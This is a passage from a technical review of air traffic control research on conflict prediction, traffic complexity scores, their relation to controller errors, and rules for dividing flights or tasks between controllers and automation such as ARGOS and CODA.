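At the time of closest approach, t, the line between the aircraft is at a right angle to their relative velocity. Campos and Marques (2020) extend this condition to curved paths in *On the Minimum Separation Between Any Pair of Flight Paths*. If t is negative, the aircraft have already passed their closest approach and are moving apart.

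Suppose A is flying east at 450 knots. B is 60 miles east and 50 miles south of A and is flying north, also at 450 knots. Then x = 60, y = −50, u = −450 and v = 450, which gives:

t = −(60 × −450 + −50 × 450) / (450² + 450²) = 49,500 / 405,000 = 0.122 hours, or 7.3 minutes

By then, each aircraft has flown 55 miles. B is 60 − 55 = 5 miles east of A and −50 + 55 = 5 miles north of it, so they are √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 miles apart. B reaches the crossing point of the two paths after 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and A arrives 80 seconds later.

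The aircraft start 78 miles apart, and the other two results are also within the limits, so B is relevant to A if their altitudes overlap. But the aircraft stay separated, because 7.1 miles is more than the required 5. If the forecast is right, the controller doesn't have to do anything.

The forecast may be wrong, however. If a stronger tailwind gives A a ground speed of 480 knots instead of 450, the same formulas give a closest approach of 4.6 miles, which is a loss of separation if the altitudes also match. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) reports that, for straight-line forecasts with uncertain positions and speeds, the chance of detecting a conflict falls below 50% if the loss of separation is due just at the end of the software's look-ahead period. The software can repeat the calculation as the aircraft get closer, but a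 system that allocates flights before they enter the sector has to rely on the early forecasts.

This is one reason the filter's limit is 12 miles rather than 5. Kumbhar (2024), in *Guiding Visual Attention to Relevant Flights in Supporting Air Traffic Controller Decision Making*, explains that the limits deliberately include a margin for uncertainty and for controllers' habit of dealing with possible problems early. The controllers' behaviour in the experiment supports a wide margin. They could use a tool that predicts how close two flights will come, and when it showed less than 10 miles, they marked the flight in 92% of cases.

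The straight-line calculation is also wrong when an aircraft is about to turn. Suppose A's planned route turns north after 30 miles. After the turn, A and B fly parallel and stay 36 miles apart. The planned-route version of the filter would drop B, but the straight-line version would keep B on the list because it would still forecast a distance of 7.1 miles.

### How well the filter works

Verkade reports that the filter has a success rate of 90.46%. This figure is its recall. Out of 461 marks by controllers, the filter reproduced 417 and missed 44, and it also flagged 123 cases that the controllers had not marked. The two versions performed very differently:

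| Version | Marks reproduced (of 461) | Extra flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line only | 299 | 17 | 65% | 95% |
| Planned route only | 409 | 121 | 89% | 77% |
| Either | 417 | 123 | 90% | 77% |

Most of the recall comes from the planned routes. The straight-line version misses many flights because it covers only the next 11 minutes, while some controllers consider a flight's whole path through the sector. Kumbhar and colleagues prefer the combined filter because they think missing a relevant flight is worse than listing an irrelevant one.

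The 90% figure is probably too optimistic for new traffic, because Kumbhar and colleagues tested the filter on the same Brussels controllers' marks they had used to set its limits. To set the limits, they plotted the marks and looked for the point where they became rare, then used earlier research to choose between the several candidates this left. A fair test would use other traffic and preferably another sector.

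The counts also include some flights more than once, since the Brussels controllers marked only 192 different flights. If a flight counts once for each controller who marked it, the recall mainly reflects the flights controllers agreed on, which are the easiest to find.

Kumbhar also tested the filter as a display aid that fades irrelevant flights on the radar screen. Eight lecturers and doctoral candidates from Delft, none of them professional controllers, managed simulated traffic with and without it. They liked the filter, but safety, performance and workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With eight participants, only a large effect would have been likely to show up.

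### From relevant flights to a complexity score

Kumbhar and colleagues suggest measuring a flight's complexity by the number of relevant flights. Software can calculate this number before the flight enters the sector, without any ratings or fitted weights. Verkade's version calculates it for both the planned route and a direct route to the exit point, then uses the lower result. It does this because automation can send a flight straight to its exit, so a flight with a complicated planned route may still be basic if the direct one is clear.

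The evidence that this number measures complexity is indirect. The correlation of 0.547 with the ratings was for flights that controllers had marked themselves, and Kumbhar and colleagues compared their filter with the marks but not with the ratings. The filter also produced 540 flags for 461 marks, about 17% more, which would make flights look somewhat more complex than controllers think they are.

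Counting relevant flights has the same weakness as counting the aircraft in a sector, because it treats them all alike. In the example above, B adds one to A's score even though the two will probably pass safely without instruction. An aircraft flying straight towards A at the same altitude would also add one. A flight with three neighbours like B would therefore score higher than one with a single head-on conflict.

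## How well complexity predicts human errors

Researchers tested the scores described so far against controllers' ratings, marks and instructions. Before using a score to take flights away from controllers, one would also want to know whether controllers lose separation between aircraft more often when the score is high.

Few researchers have measured this. Förster and Fricke found 1,910 records in four research databases, but only six analyses that put a number on the link between complexity or workload and safety:

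| What researchers predicted | What they predicted it from | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions around US airports | Traffic, complexity and staffing | 0.61 and 0.81 |
| Operational errors | Number of aircraft in the sector | 0.989 |
| "Propensity", a safety score from a European project | Complexity features and workload ratings | 0.30 |
| Collision probability | 19 complexity features | 0.37–0.45 |
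| Collision risk | Complexity features | 0.5 |
| Potential losses of separation | Flights per day | 0.88 |
| Potential losses of separation | Complexity score | 0.91 |

Only the near mid-air collisions and operational errors are recorded events. In the other analyses, researchers calculated the danger from traffic data or simulations.

The R² values also describe different kinds of variation. For near mid-air collisions, Gifford and colleagues (1991) compared whole areas around airports, 23 of one type and 120 of another. Such a model can show which areas have more near misses, but not when a controller in one of them is likely to make a mistake. It also treats complexity as partly a result of traffic, and attributes to complexity alone only the variation that the number of aircraft does not explain.

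### Two weeks of European traffic

The highest values for complexity itself come from Pejovic, Netjasov and Crnogorac (2019), in *Analysis of Relationship between Air Traffic Demand, Safety and Complexity*. They studied traffic above 19,500 feet over six countries, including France and Germany, during one week in July and one in November 2017. For each day, they compared the number of flights and a complexity score with the number of potential losses of separation. The resulting R² values depend heavily on whether the two weeks are combined:

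| Comparison | Both weeks | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights and complexity | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Flights and potential losses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Complexity and potential losses | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Over both weeks, the complexity score is hardly a better predictor than the number of flights, and the two are almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.98). Much of this agreement comes from the seasons, because the July days had more flights, higher complexity and more potential losses than the November days. Any two quantities that differ this much between summer and winter will correlate well.

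Within each week, the R² values are lower, and complexity predicts errors better than the flight count does, especially in July. This is better evidence for complexity than the 0.91, but each weekly value is based on only seven days. With seven data points, R² has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The July value is above that threshold, and the November value is just below it.

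The outcome was also measured imprecisely. Software checked every 10 seconds whether any two aircraft were less than 4.5 miles apart horizontally and less than 900 feet apart vertically, which is 10% below the normal minimums. It used estimated flight paths based on the flight plan. Eurocontrol's system corrected these paths only when radar showed a large enough deviation, such as 10 miles sideways. An aircraft could therefore be several miles from its estimated position without triggering a correction, and the normal horizontal minimum is only 5 miles.

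The software found 547 potential losses among the 131,268 July flights, or about 4 per 1,000. In the FAA data discussed below, en-route centres recorded at most about 3 operational errors per 100,000 flights. The first rate is more than 100 times the second, which suggests that most of the potential losses never became actual losses, although the two rates come from different airspace and were counted differently.

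Part of the correlation may also come from how the two quantities were measured. The complexity score measures how often aircraft share a block of airspace 20 miles square and 3,000 feet high, and whether they are climbing, crossing or flying at different speeds. Pejovic and colleagues used the same estimated paths to calculate this score and to find aircraft that were too close together.

### Nineteen features and forty samples

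Regression can produce a respectable R² from features that have nothing to do with the outcome, because each extra feature helps it to fit random quirks in the data. If the features are pure noise, the expected value is:

expected R² = number of features / (number of samples − 1)

Schelbert and colleagues (2012) had 19 complexity features and 40 one-hour samples of traffic, ten from each of four scenarios. A regression with that many features and samples would give an average R² of 19/39, or 0.49, from noise alone, which is above the 0.37 to 0.45 in the table. Förster and Fricke do not make clear whether the regression used all 19 features and all 40 samples at once, so the comparison may not be exact. Schelbert and colleagues found no significant correlation between complexity and collision probability.

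Vogel and colleagues (2013) used the same features to predict collision risk and reached 0.5. They also paired the traffic at one moment with the risk at a later one, which makes sense if complexity is to serve as a warning. But collisions are so rare that their risk has to be estimated with a model, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about pilots, controllers and equipment.

Förster and Fricke conclude that losses of separation are a more suitable measure of safety than collision probability, because they are closer to controllers' everyday work and gave higher R² values. The higher R² values are weak support for this conclusion, because the analyses that produced them also averaged or added up the most data before fitting. The clearest example is the R² of 0.989 for operational errors.

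### Errors per hour at each traffic level

Murphy (2007), in *NextGen and Safety*, a set of FAA slides, uses the operational errors that US en-route centres recorded from fiscal year 2002 to 2005. For each error, the FAA knew how many aircraft were in the sector. Murphy counted the errors at each number of aircraft and divided by the time that sectors spent with that number. A curve through the resulting rates has this formula, where n is the number of aircraft:

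errors per million sector hours = 2.6279 × n^2.4279

| Aircraft in the sector | Errors per million hours | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 13,100 |
| 10 | 704 | 1,420 |
| 20 | 3,788 | 264 |

Förster and Fricke print the exponent as 2.479, which would give about 790 errors at 10 aircraft and 4,400 at 20. The rest of their formula is identical to Murphy's, so they probably dropped a digit.

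Doubling the aircraft from 10 to 20 makes an error 5.4 times as likely. Much of this increase may come from the growing number of aircraft pairs that could come into conflict, rather than from the controller coping less well. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, 4.2 times as many. If a controller mishandled the same small share of pairs at every traffic level, the error rate would still rise more than fourfold. A machine would face the same increase in pairs, so a steep rise in human errors does not by itself show that a machine would do better in heavy traffic.

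The R² of 0.989 measures how closely the curve fits the average rates, with one data point for each number of aircraft. When Murphy plotted one point for each centre instead, comparing its annual traffic with its rate of more serious errors, R² was 0.68. Neither figure measures how well the number of aircraft predicts whether a particular hour will contain an error.

To see how large the difference is, suppose a sector spends half its hours with 10 aircraft and half with 20, and that Murphy's formula is exactly right. The chance of an error is then 0.07% in the quieter hours and 0.38% in the busier ones. R² for individual hours is the variation between the two groups divided by the total variation:

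R² = 0.00154² / (0.00225 × 0.99775) = 0.001

Here 0.00154 is half the difference between the two chances and 0.00225 is their average. The number of aircraft predicts the average rates perfectly but accounts for only a thousandth of the variation between hours, because nearly all hours, busy or quiet, have no error.

### Ranking hours and predicting errors

An alarm that went off in every hour with 20 aircraft would give about 263 false alarms for each correct one, and controllers would soon ignore it. It would also miss most errors, since errors happen most often with 8 to 10 aircraft in the sector and sectors rarely hold more than 10. If a sector spends 100 hours with 9 aircraft for every hour with 20, the 9-aircraft hours will produce about 14 times as many errors in total, even though an error is much less likely in any one of them.

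The same formula can still be useful for decisions that apply to all busy hours. Suppose managers split a sector with 20 aircraft into two sectors with 10 each. In a million hours, the original sector would have 3,788 errors, while the two new sectors would have 704 each, or 1,408 together. The split would reduce errors by 63%, and managers wouldn't need to predict which hours would have errors. This calculation assumes that the extra aircraft cause the extra errors and that the split creates no new problems at the boundary.

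An allocation rule resembles the sector split more than the alarm. It can move flights to automation whenever the score is high, though most of the time the controller would have managed without help. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm each unnecessary transfer does. If the automation handles the flights safely, the harm is small. If it makes its own mistakes or leaves the controller with awkward mixed conflicts, those problems occur in all 264 hours, while the error it was meant to prevent would have occurred in one.

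### What complexity adds to the aircraft count

Murphy's predictor was a plain aircraft count. Evidence that other features matter too comes mainly from smaller FAA studies. Seelhorst and Hansen (2013), in *Impacts of Reporting Rules and Facility Consolidation on Recorded Operational Errors*, report that Rodgers and Nye found complexity still predicted the number of errors after accounting for traffic volume. Pfleiderer, Manning and Goldman (2007), in *Relationship of Complexity Factor Ratings With Operational Errors*, found that at the Indianapolis centre a sector's altitude and size together had a correlation of 0.70 with its number of errors (R² of about 0.49). Because altitude and size are fixed, they can help decide which sectors need attention but not at what time of day.

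Pfleiderer and Manning (2007), in *Prediction and Classification of Operational Errors and Routine Operations*, tested whether features such as intersecting flight paths and the number of flights handed over between sectors could distinguish recordings of traffic around operational errors at Indianapolis from recordings of routine traffic. This is closer to the question that matters for an allocation rule. In FAA studies of this kind, the models classified 75% to 80% of samples correctly.

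The researchers assembled these samples so that errors were common. Errors are rare in real traffic, so this result would be less useful there than the contrast with an R² of 0.001 suggests. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of hours with an error and 80% of hours without one, and it monitors a million hours with 10 aircraft in the sector. About 704 of these hours contain an error, and the model flags 563 of them. It also wrongly flags a fifth of the other 999,296 hours, or almost 200,000, so only one flag in 356 is correct.

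The 80% may also be too high for new traffic. The errors at Indianapolis happened between September 2001 and December 2003, but the routine traffic came from three days in May 2003. Some of the differences the model found could be between those three days and the rest of the period, rather than between errors and routine traffic.

Radio communication also shows that a factor can be common among errors and still predict them poorly. Controllers sometimes fail to notice that a pilot has repeated an instruction incorrectly. Research on recorded communications found that few of these lapses led to an operational error, although a sizeable share of operational errors involved one. Complex traffic may likewise be present in many errors, even though controllers usually handle it without making one.

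### Errors that nobody recorded

Seelhorst and Hansen studied approach control at 16 large US facilities from October 2004 to June 2009. The facilities recorded 1,798 errors in 27,710 facility-days, so at least 93% of those days had none. The researchers used Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events, to relate each day's errors to traffic, weather and reporting rules.

At first, errors seemed to rise with traffic to the power of only 1.31. The exponent was low because four of the facilities are really several smaller ones in the same building. Merging two identical facilities doubles both traffic and errors, even if errors within each part rise with the square of traffic. Once the model distinguished these combined facilities from the others, the exponent rose to 2.04, not far from Murphy's result.

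The model also linked worse weather to more errors, about 73% more for an extra 10 knots of wind and about 14% more for each mile of lost visibility. A stand-in for traffic complexity, the share of flights landing or taking off within the area, was a less reliable predictor. Seelhorst and Hansen expected a larger share to go with more errors. Their first model showed this, but after they separated out the combined facilities, a larger share was associated with fewer errors.

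The most worrying result is that the number of recorded errors seems to depend on how thoroughly errors are reported. When auditors examined the New York facility for 45 days in 2005, it recorded about 46 times as many errors as it otherwise would have, according to the model. Other things being equal, recorded errors also nearly doubled across all facilities after June 2007, when the FAA removed a reason for controllers not to report the mildest violations by no longer classifying them as operational errors. The count still includes these violations, so the increase probably reflects better reporting rather than worse control.

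A model fitted to error records will underestimate the danger of complex traffic if controllers report errors less often when they are busy, and overestimate it if supervisors watch busy sectors more closely. En-route data have less of this problem because software detects losses of separation, but approach facilities had no such system in general use at the time.

### How new tools change the risk

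In the years Murphy studied, the FAA was introducing the User Request Evaluation Tool, software that warns controllers of conflicts well in advance. To estimate the tool's effect, Murphy fitted the relation between traffic and errors separately for the periods before and after its introduction. At five centres, controllers made 420 errors with the tool in the periods the model covered. The relation from before the tool's introduction would have predicted 759 errors for the same traffic.

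This is a 45% reduction, but it probably overstates the tool's overall effect, because all five centres had a statistically significant change and the others may have benefited less. Of the 17 centres that Murphy compared, six had a significantly lower error rate after they received the tool and none had a significantly higher one.

Murphy attributes the improvement to lower workload, since controllers could spend more time observing and planning and less on keeping the system going. The tool also finds conflicts that a controller might have overlooked, so it could have prevented errors without reducing workload. In either case, controllers handled 15 aircraft more safely with the tool than without it. A threshold based on error data from before the tool would therefore transfer flights to automation earlier than necessary.

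### Errors in light traffic and after peaks

Murphy divides the number of operational errors at each traffic level by the time sectors spend at that level, and finds that the error rate keeps rising with traffic. Most errors happen with 8 to 10 aircraft in the sector, well below the usual limits of 14 to 20, which Murphy attributes to sectors spending far more time at these levels than at very high ones.

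The same correction is needed when asking how errors depend on how long a controller has worked without a break. In an FAA study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers divided the errors in each ten-minute interval by the number of controllers working at that point. Every controller who takes over a sector works the first ten minutes, but fewer are still working two hours later, so a plain count of errors would make the start of a session look more dangerous than it is.

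Having too little to do could still be dangerous, even after correcting for time. Förster and Fricke call this underload and say that boredom, distraction or careless habits then reduce safety. They cite a simulation by Edwards and colleagues (2012) in which safety problems were more frequent at lower workload. Murphy could not have detected such an effect in the quietest traffic with his separate formulas for individual centres, because he left out periods with fewer than three aircraft. A formula that is a power of the aircraft count also cannot show risk falling and then rising as the count increases.

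The aircraft count may be the same before and after a peak in traffic, but the risk of error may differ. Masalonis and colleagues cite a 2001 simulation by L. Murphy and Smith in which errors appeared more likely after a peak than during it. The controllers may have relaxed too early, or may still have been catching up with postponed work. A sector with 10 aircraft on the way down from 18 would then be riskier than one with 10 on the way up from 4, but both fall in the same group in Murphy's error rates. To test this, researchers would have to compare hours with equal traffic according to what happened in the preceding half hour.

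Neither dynamic density nor the count of relevant flights accounts for the traffic the controller has just handled. A rule that allocated flights using either measure would return them to the controller as soon as the traffic became simpler. If the 2001 simulation is right, that is when the controller is most likely to make a mistake.

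## How a complexity score becomes an allocation

To turn a complexity score into an allocation, designers have to decide at which scores the machine gets the work. Two European projects have chosen opposite policies. Maastricht's ARGOS programme plans to give basic flights to automation and leave difficult ones to controllers. The CODA project gives its assistant, which takes on only support tasks, more work when demand on the controller rises.

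When a sector gets busier, each flight has more relevant flights around it, so fewer flights count as basic and ARGOS's policy leaves a larger share of the traffic with the controller. CODA's policy instead moves routine tasks from the controller to the assistant.

ARGOS's policy assumes that automation can handle basic flights reliably. Verkade adds that controllers are more likely to stay alert if they keep the demanding flights. The policy also assumes that handing over the basic flights saves controllers a useful amount of work, which is less obvious because these flights need little attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a basic flight takes one minute of a controller's attention and any other flight takes four. If 10 of 20 flights are basic, automation handles half the flights but only 10 of the 50 minutes of work, or 20%.

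CODA's policy assumes that the controller is the bottleneck and that the assistant does routine tasks equally well in any traffic. It also assumes that software can detect when a controller needs help, and that accepting the help takes less effort than it saves. The last assumption is most doubtful at the peak, when the controller has the least time to check what the assistant is doing.

A control centre could adopt both policies, because ARGOS divides flights and CODA divides the tasks within them.

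### ARGOS and Maastricht's test for basic flights

ARGOS stands for ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System. It is designed to send its instructions by datalink, so it can fully control only aircraft that have the equipment. For other aircraft it can still advise the controller. Maastricht plans to introduce it in three stages, of which Verkade's thesis gives two different versions:

| Stage | Version in the thesis's main article | Version in its background report |
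|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARGOS suggests routes and solutions to conflicts | ARGOS suggests a plan for each flight |
| 2 | ARGOS also sends instructions, once the controller approves them | ARGOS manages some flights and the controller manages the rest |
| 3 | ARGOS handles basic flights without supervision | ARGOS manages all flights and the controller monitors those it flags as difficult |

In the main article's version, the traffic is first divided at stage 3, and ARGOS alone is responsible for the basic flights, although it can ask for human supervision. In the background report's version, the traffic is first divided at stage 2, and the controller remains responsible for every flight. A wrongly allocated flight is more dangerous in the main article's version because nobody is required to watch it.

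When Verkade described ARGOS in 2026, it was helping controllers detect and solve conflicts. It had not reached either form of stage 3, and autonomous control was still a goal. In a press release from EUROCONTROL, which runs the Maastricht centre, director Peggy Devestel lists automation among the new technologies the centre wants to explore as it plans for 2026 and beyond.

Maastricht has developed its own test for deciding which flights are basic. Some time before a flight enters the sector, software runs several checks, and the result then holds until the flight leaves:

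1. **Datalink.** A flight without datalink is not basic.
2. **Past direct routes.** The software looked up earlier flights with the same departure airport, destination and exit point. If controllers had ever given one of them a direct route, the new flight was not basic. Maastricht dropped this check because more than 95% of the flights in one sector had received a direct route at least once.
3. **Interactions.** The software counts the other flights that will come within 8 miles and 1,000 feet. It does this for the planned route and for direct routes that controllers have used in the past. A flight with two or more interactions is not basic.
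4. **Interaction with a difficult flight.** If a flight has only one interaction, but the other flight is not basic, neither is this one.

Maastricht added the fourth check later. Suppose flights A and B interact. If A also interacts with a third flight, A is non-basic, and the fourth check makes B non-basic too. If A and B interact only with each other, both can go to automation. Both flights get the same classification in either case, so the test avoids every foreseeable mixed conflict, provided that the software counts interactions the same way for both flights and the forecasts hold.

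The disadvantage is that a single interaction with a difficult flight excludes a flight from automation. In dense traffic, few basic flights may be left. Verkade had no results showing how many flights passed the test.

### An allocator with three steps

Verkade's own allocator decides one minute before a flight enters the sector. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. **Relevant flights.** A flight with fewer than 5 relevant flights is basic and provisionally goes to automation. A flight with 5 or more provisionally goes to the person.
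2. **Minimum share.** If the person or the automation controls less than 25% of the flights in the sector, that side gets the new flight, whatever its complexity. This is meant to keep the person engaged and make the automation's contribution worthwhile.
3. **Relevant flights on the other side.** If more than 70% of the flight's relevant flights belong to the side that would not get it, the flight goes to that side instead.

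If neither the second nor the third step changes anything, the provisional choice stands. The software repeats the calculation every ten seconds and may suggest moving the flight, but only the controller can move it.

The threshold of 5 can't be compared directly with Maastricht's limit of two interactions because the two methods count different things. The filter for relevant flights includes aircraft that will come within 12 miles, compared with 8 miles in Maastricht's test, so it will usually find more. A threshold from one system therefore can't be copied into another that counts flights differently.

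In an example sector with 18 flights, the person controls 10 and the automation controls 8. A new flight about to enter has 4 relevant flights, so it counts as basic and provisionally goes to automation. The person controls 56% of the traffic and the automation 44%, so the minimum share does not change this assignment. But the person controls 3 of the 4 relevant flights, or 75%, which is above the limit, so the new flight goes to the person. This leaves one relevant flight under the other side's control instead of three.

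If the person had controlled only 2 of the 4 relevant flights (50%), the new flight would have stayed with the automation. The percentage changes in large steps because there are so few relevant flights. With three, having two on the other side makes 67%, which is allowed, so the new flight switches sides only if all three are on the other side. With one, the share is either 0% or 100%, so the new flight always goes to whichever side controls that flight.

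The third step can also send difficult flights to the automation. The first step provisionally gives a flight with 8 relevant flights to the person, but if the automation controls 6 of those 8, the share is again 75% and the automation gets the flight. The second step can do the same. If the automation has only 4 of 20 flights, it receives the next one, even if that flight has 12 relevant flights and the first step would have given it to the person.

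The allocator also doesn't check whether the automation can solve the flight's conflicts. Verkade's automation solves conflicts only by changing altitude. A flight with one relevant flight counts as very easy even if the only safe solution is a turn, which the automation can't use.

### What happened in 51 simulated runs

Verkade first tested the allocator in simulations without controllers. The traffic came from the Brussels sector group on a fairly busy day in September 2023. Each run lasted 25 minutes and involved 70 aircraft.

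Verkade tested seven combinations of settings, each with two traffic samples and three starting conditions, for a total of 42 runs. In the three starting conditions, the flights already in the sector belonged to the automation, to the person or to whichever side the allocator chose. Another nine runs tested versions with one or two steps switched off. The settings were the number of relevant flights (3, 5 or 7), the minimum share (15%, 25% or 35%) and the limit for relevant flights on the other side (50%, 60% or 70%). Verkade chose these values to see how sensitive the allocator was to each setting and did not search for the best defaults.

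The 51 runs produced 57 events, meaning short-term conflict alerts or losses of separation. Seventeen runs had no event, 17 had one, 11 had two and 6 had three. In 51 of the 57 events, the person was responsible for one aircraft and the automation for the other. In the other 6, the automation was responsible for both.

If each side controls half the flights, there are about twice as many mixed pairs as pairs in which both aircraft belong to the automation. But the simulations had more than eight times as many events in mixed pairs as in automation-only pairs. A likely reason is that nobody was controlling the person's flights. They followed their flight plans without avoiding anyone, so the automation had to solve every mixed conflict by moving its own aircraft up or down. A controller would probably have prevented some of the alerts. The total also leaves out conflicts between two of the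 person's flights.

The 6 events between automated aircraft are better evidence about the automation, because it controlled both aircraft and still failed to keep them far enough apart to avoid an alert. The total of 57 events is weaker evidence than 57 independent events would be, because the runs replayed the same two traffic samples and some pairs of aircraft may have caused events in several runs.

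Most conflicts arose shortly after the allocator gave a flight to the automation. The automation took control only when the flight entered the sector, and by then it sometimes had to act immediately. If two aircraft are due to lose separation within two minutes of sector entry, the two-minute conflict alert will sound before the automation can give its first instruction.

One remedy is to decide earlier, but this relies on forecasts that become outdated when aircraft already in the sector receive new instructions. Verkade prefers to connect the allocator to the automation. The automation would first try to solve the flight's conflicts, and if it found no solution, the flight would go to the person even if it had few relevant flights. This would directly check whether the automation can handle a flight instead of assuming that simple flights are easy for it.

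### Why trying to reduce mixed interactions failed

Verkade looked more closely at two versions of the allocator. One used only the number of relevant flights. The other used all three steps but lowered the limit for relevant flights on the other side from 70% to 50%, so most flights went to whichever side already controlled the majority of their relevant flights. This should reduce the number of mixed interactions, meaning relevant flights controlled by the other side.

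Flights generally had more mixed interactions at the moment of allocation than under the version that ignored these interactions, even though the third step decided 57% of the assignments. The first step decided 38%, and the minimum share decided the rest.

Verkade attributes the failure to even splits. With the 50% limit, 18 of the 70 flights had exactly half of their relevant flights on each side, compared with 8 under the simpler version. If a flight has six relevant flights and each side controls three, there will be three mixed interactions whichever side gets it. This explains why the rule could not help those flights, but not why even splits became more common.

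A possible explanation is that the allocator assigns one flight at a time and can't change earlier assignments. The best available choice for one flight may therefore leave the traffic badly divided for the next. The simpler version may also keep interacting flights together by accident, because flights with many relevant flights are often relevant to one another, and it assigns them all to the person.

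The lower limit of 50% also undermined the purpose of the allocator, because the person generally received less complex flights than the automation did. Under the simpler version, the flights assigned to the person had a median of about seven relevant flights, and those assigned to the automation had a median of about two.

Maastricht's fourth check is also meant to avoid mixed conflicts, but it only moves flights from the automation to the person. It can reduce the automation's share, but it can't give the automation a difficult flight. Verkade's third step can move flights in either direction, which preserves more of the automation's share but sometimes sends the automation the wrong flights.

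Another approach is to allocate flights in groups. Verkade describes a scheme by Finck and colleagues for dividing traffic among several human controllers. It checks, in order, whether a flight belongs to a cluster of nearby flights, belongs to a common traffic flow, or has a conflict. If one of these applies, the flight goes to the controller who already has the related traffic. Otherwise it goes to the controller with the fewest aircraft. The combined scheme did not have the expected effects either, although the test was small.

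### CODA's rule for changing modes

CODA's rule starts from the controller's situation instead of the individual flight. As Veyrié and colleagues describe it, software rates three things as low (1), medium (2) or high (3):

- **Traffic**, based on features such as the number of aircraft, entries into the sector and converging flights.
- **Task load**, based on logged events such as radar contact, handovers and pending routine tasks.
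- **Mental state**, based on signs of strain or fatigue in measurements such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. A high rating means that the controller needs more support.

Each has a rating for now and a prediction for the near future. A weighted sum combines the two:

score = (weight for now × current rating) + (weight for the future × predicted rating)

The weights add up to 1. A larger weight for the future makes the assistant respond earlier, but also makes it depend more on the forecast.

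The rule then takes the highest of the three scores as the overall demand. If traffic scores 3 and task load and mental state each score 1, the demand is 3. An average would give 1.7 and hide the heavy traffic. The disadvantage is that one mistaken high score is enough to increase the assistant's role.

The demand determines which of three modes the assistant uses: Manual (only inform), Proactive-Light (propose tasks) or Proactive-Strong (start tasks unless the controller objects). To keep the assistant from switching rapidly between modes, the threshold for moving up is higher than the one for moving back down (hysteresis). The demand must also stay at or beyond the threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, and this time is at least as long for moving down as for moving up.

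Proactive-Strong also requires a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. Without one, the assistant can go no further than Proactive-Light, whatever the traffic and task load.

Veyrié and colleagues give the thresholds and waiting times only as symbols, so the values in this example are invented:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights for now and the future | 0.5 and 0.5 |
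| Manual to Proactive-Light | demand of 2.0 or more for 2 minutes |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | demand of 2.5 or more for 2 minutes |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | demand of 2.0 or less for 4 minutes |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | demand of 1.5 or less for 4 minutes |

Software takes a reading every two minutes and starts counting again after each change of mode. The mental-state estimate is reliable and stays low throughout, so traffic and task load determine the demand. The ratings below are also invented:

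| Minute | Traffic (now, predicted) | Task load (now, predicted) | Demand | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | Manual |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2.0 | Manual |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2.5 | Proactive-Light |
| 6 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 8 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 10 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 12 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 2.5 | Proactive-Strong |
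| 14 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 16 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | Proactive-Strong |
| 18 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | Proactive-Light |
| 20 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | Proactive-Light |
| 22 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | Manual |

At minute 2, traffic is still light, but a predicted peak raises its score to (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2.0. At minute 4, the demand is still high enough, so the assistant moves to Proactive-Light just as traffic starts to build. The demand drops to 2.0 at minute 10 but is back at 2.5 by minute 12, and the assistant stays in Proactive-Strong throughout. With a single threshold of 2.5 and no waiting time, it would have left Proactive-Strong at minute 10, returned at minute 12 and left again at minute 14.

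The waiting times also keep the help in place for a while after the peak. This could be useful if errors are more likely just after a peak than during it, as the 2001 simulation by L. Murphy and Smith suggested. In the example, the assistant stays in Proactive-Strong until minute 18, although the demand was last above 2.0 at minute 12.

The example also shows that the assistant can enter Proactive-Strong, its strongest mode, while the controller is fresh. This mode requires a reliable estimate of mental state, but the estimate doesn't have to show strain. A high mental-state score can also raise the demand in light traffic. Veyrié and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that strain should support a change only when traffic or task load is also high, but taking the maximum of the three scores does not enforce this.

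Losing the mental-state estimate can cause a sudden drop in automation. The rule lists a lost estimate as a reason to move from Proactive-Light to Manual, although traffic and task load alone are enough to move the assistant from Manual to Proactive-Light. If a sensor failed at minute 8, the busiest point, the assistant would have to leave Proactive-Strong. This fallback, though meant to be safe, would return tasks to the controller when demand is highest.

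### Choosing CODA's thresholds

The three ratings, each with a current and a predicted value, can be combined in 3⁶ = 729 ways. To make the policy easier to inspect, Veyrié and colleagues also express it as a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in more automation, less automation or no change. The tree is about four questions deep, so a designer can read each path as a rule, such as increasing automation when traffic is high or about to become high.

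To see which changes people find sensible, the researchers asked project partners, students and expert controllers what the assistant should do in given combinations of traffic, task load and mental state, and collected 215 judgements. These can show where designers and users disagree, but not which thresholds reduce errors, because nobody measured how controllers performed after the recommended change.

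Controllers who reviewed the prototype in workshops were more concerned about timing. They wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead and found three minutes uncomfortable, because an upcoming change affects how they plan the traffic. In Proactive-Strong, the prototype gave them five seconds to veto a task, which they considered much too short. They thought 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take back any task the assistant had not yet started.

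### Tasks that CODA may not take over

The mode determines how much initiative the assistant has, but separate rules limit which tasks it can take. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues set out 14 principles for the assistant based on earlier research and discussed them with three former controllers. One principle is that the controller always performs the critical tasks. Another is that the assistant must not take over more work than the controller could safely take back if the assistant failed.

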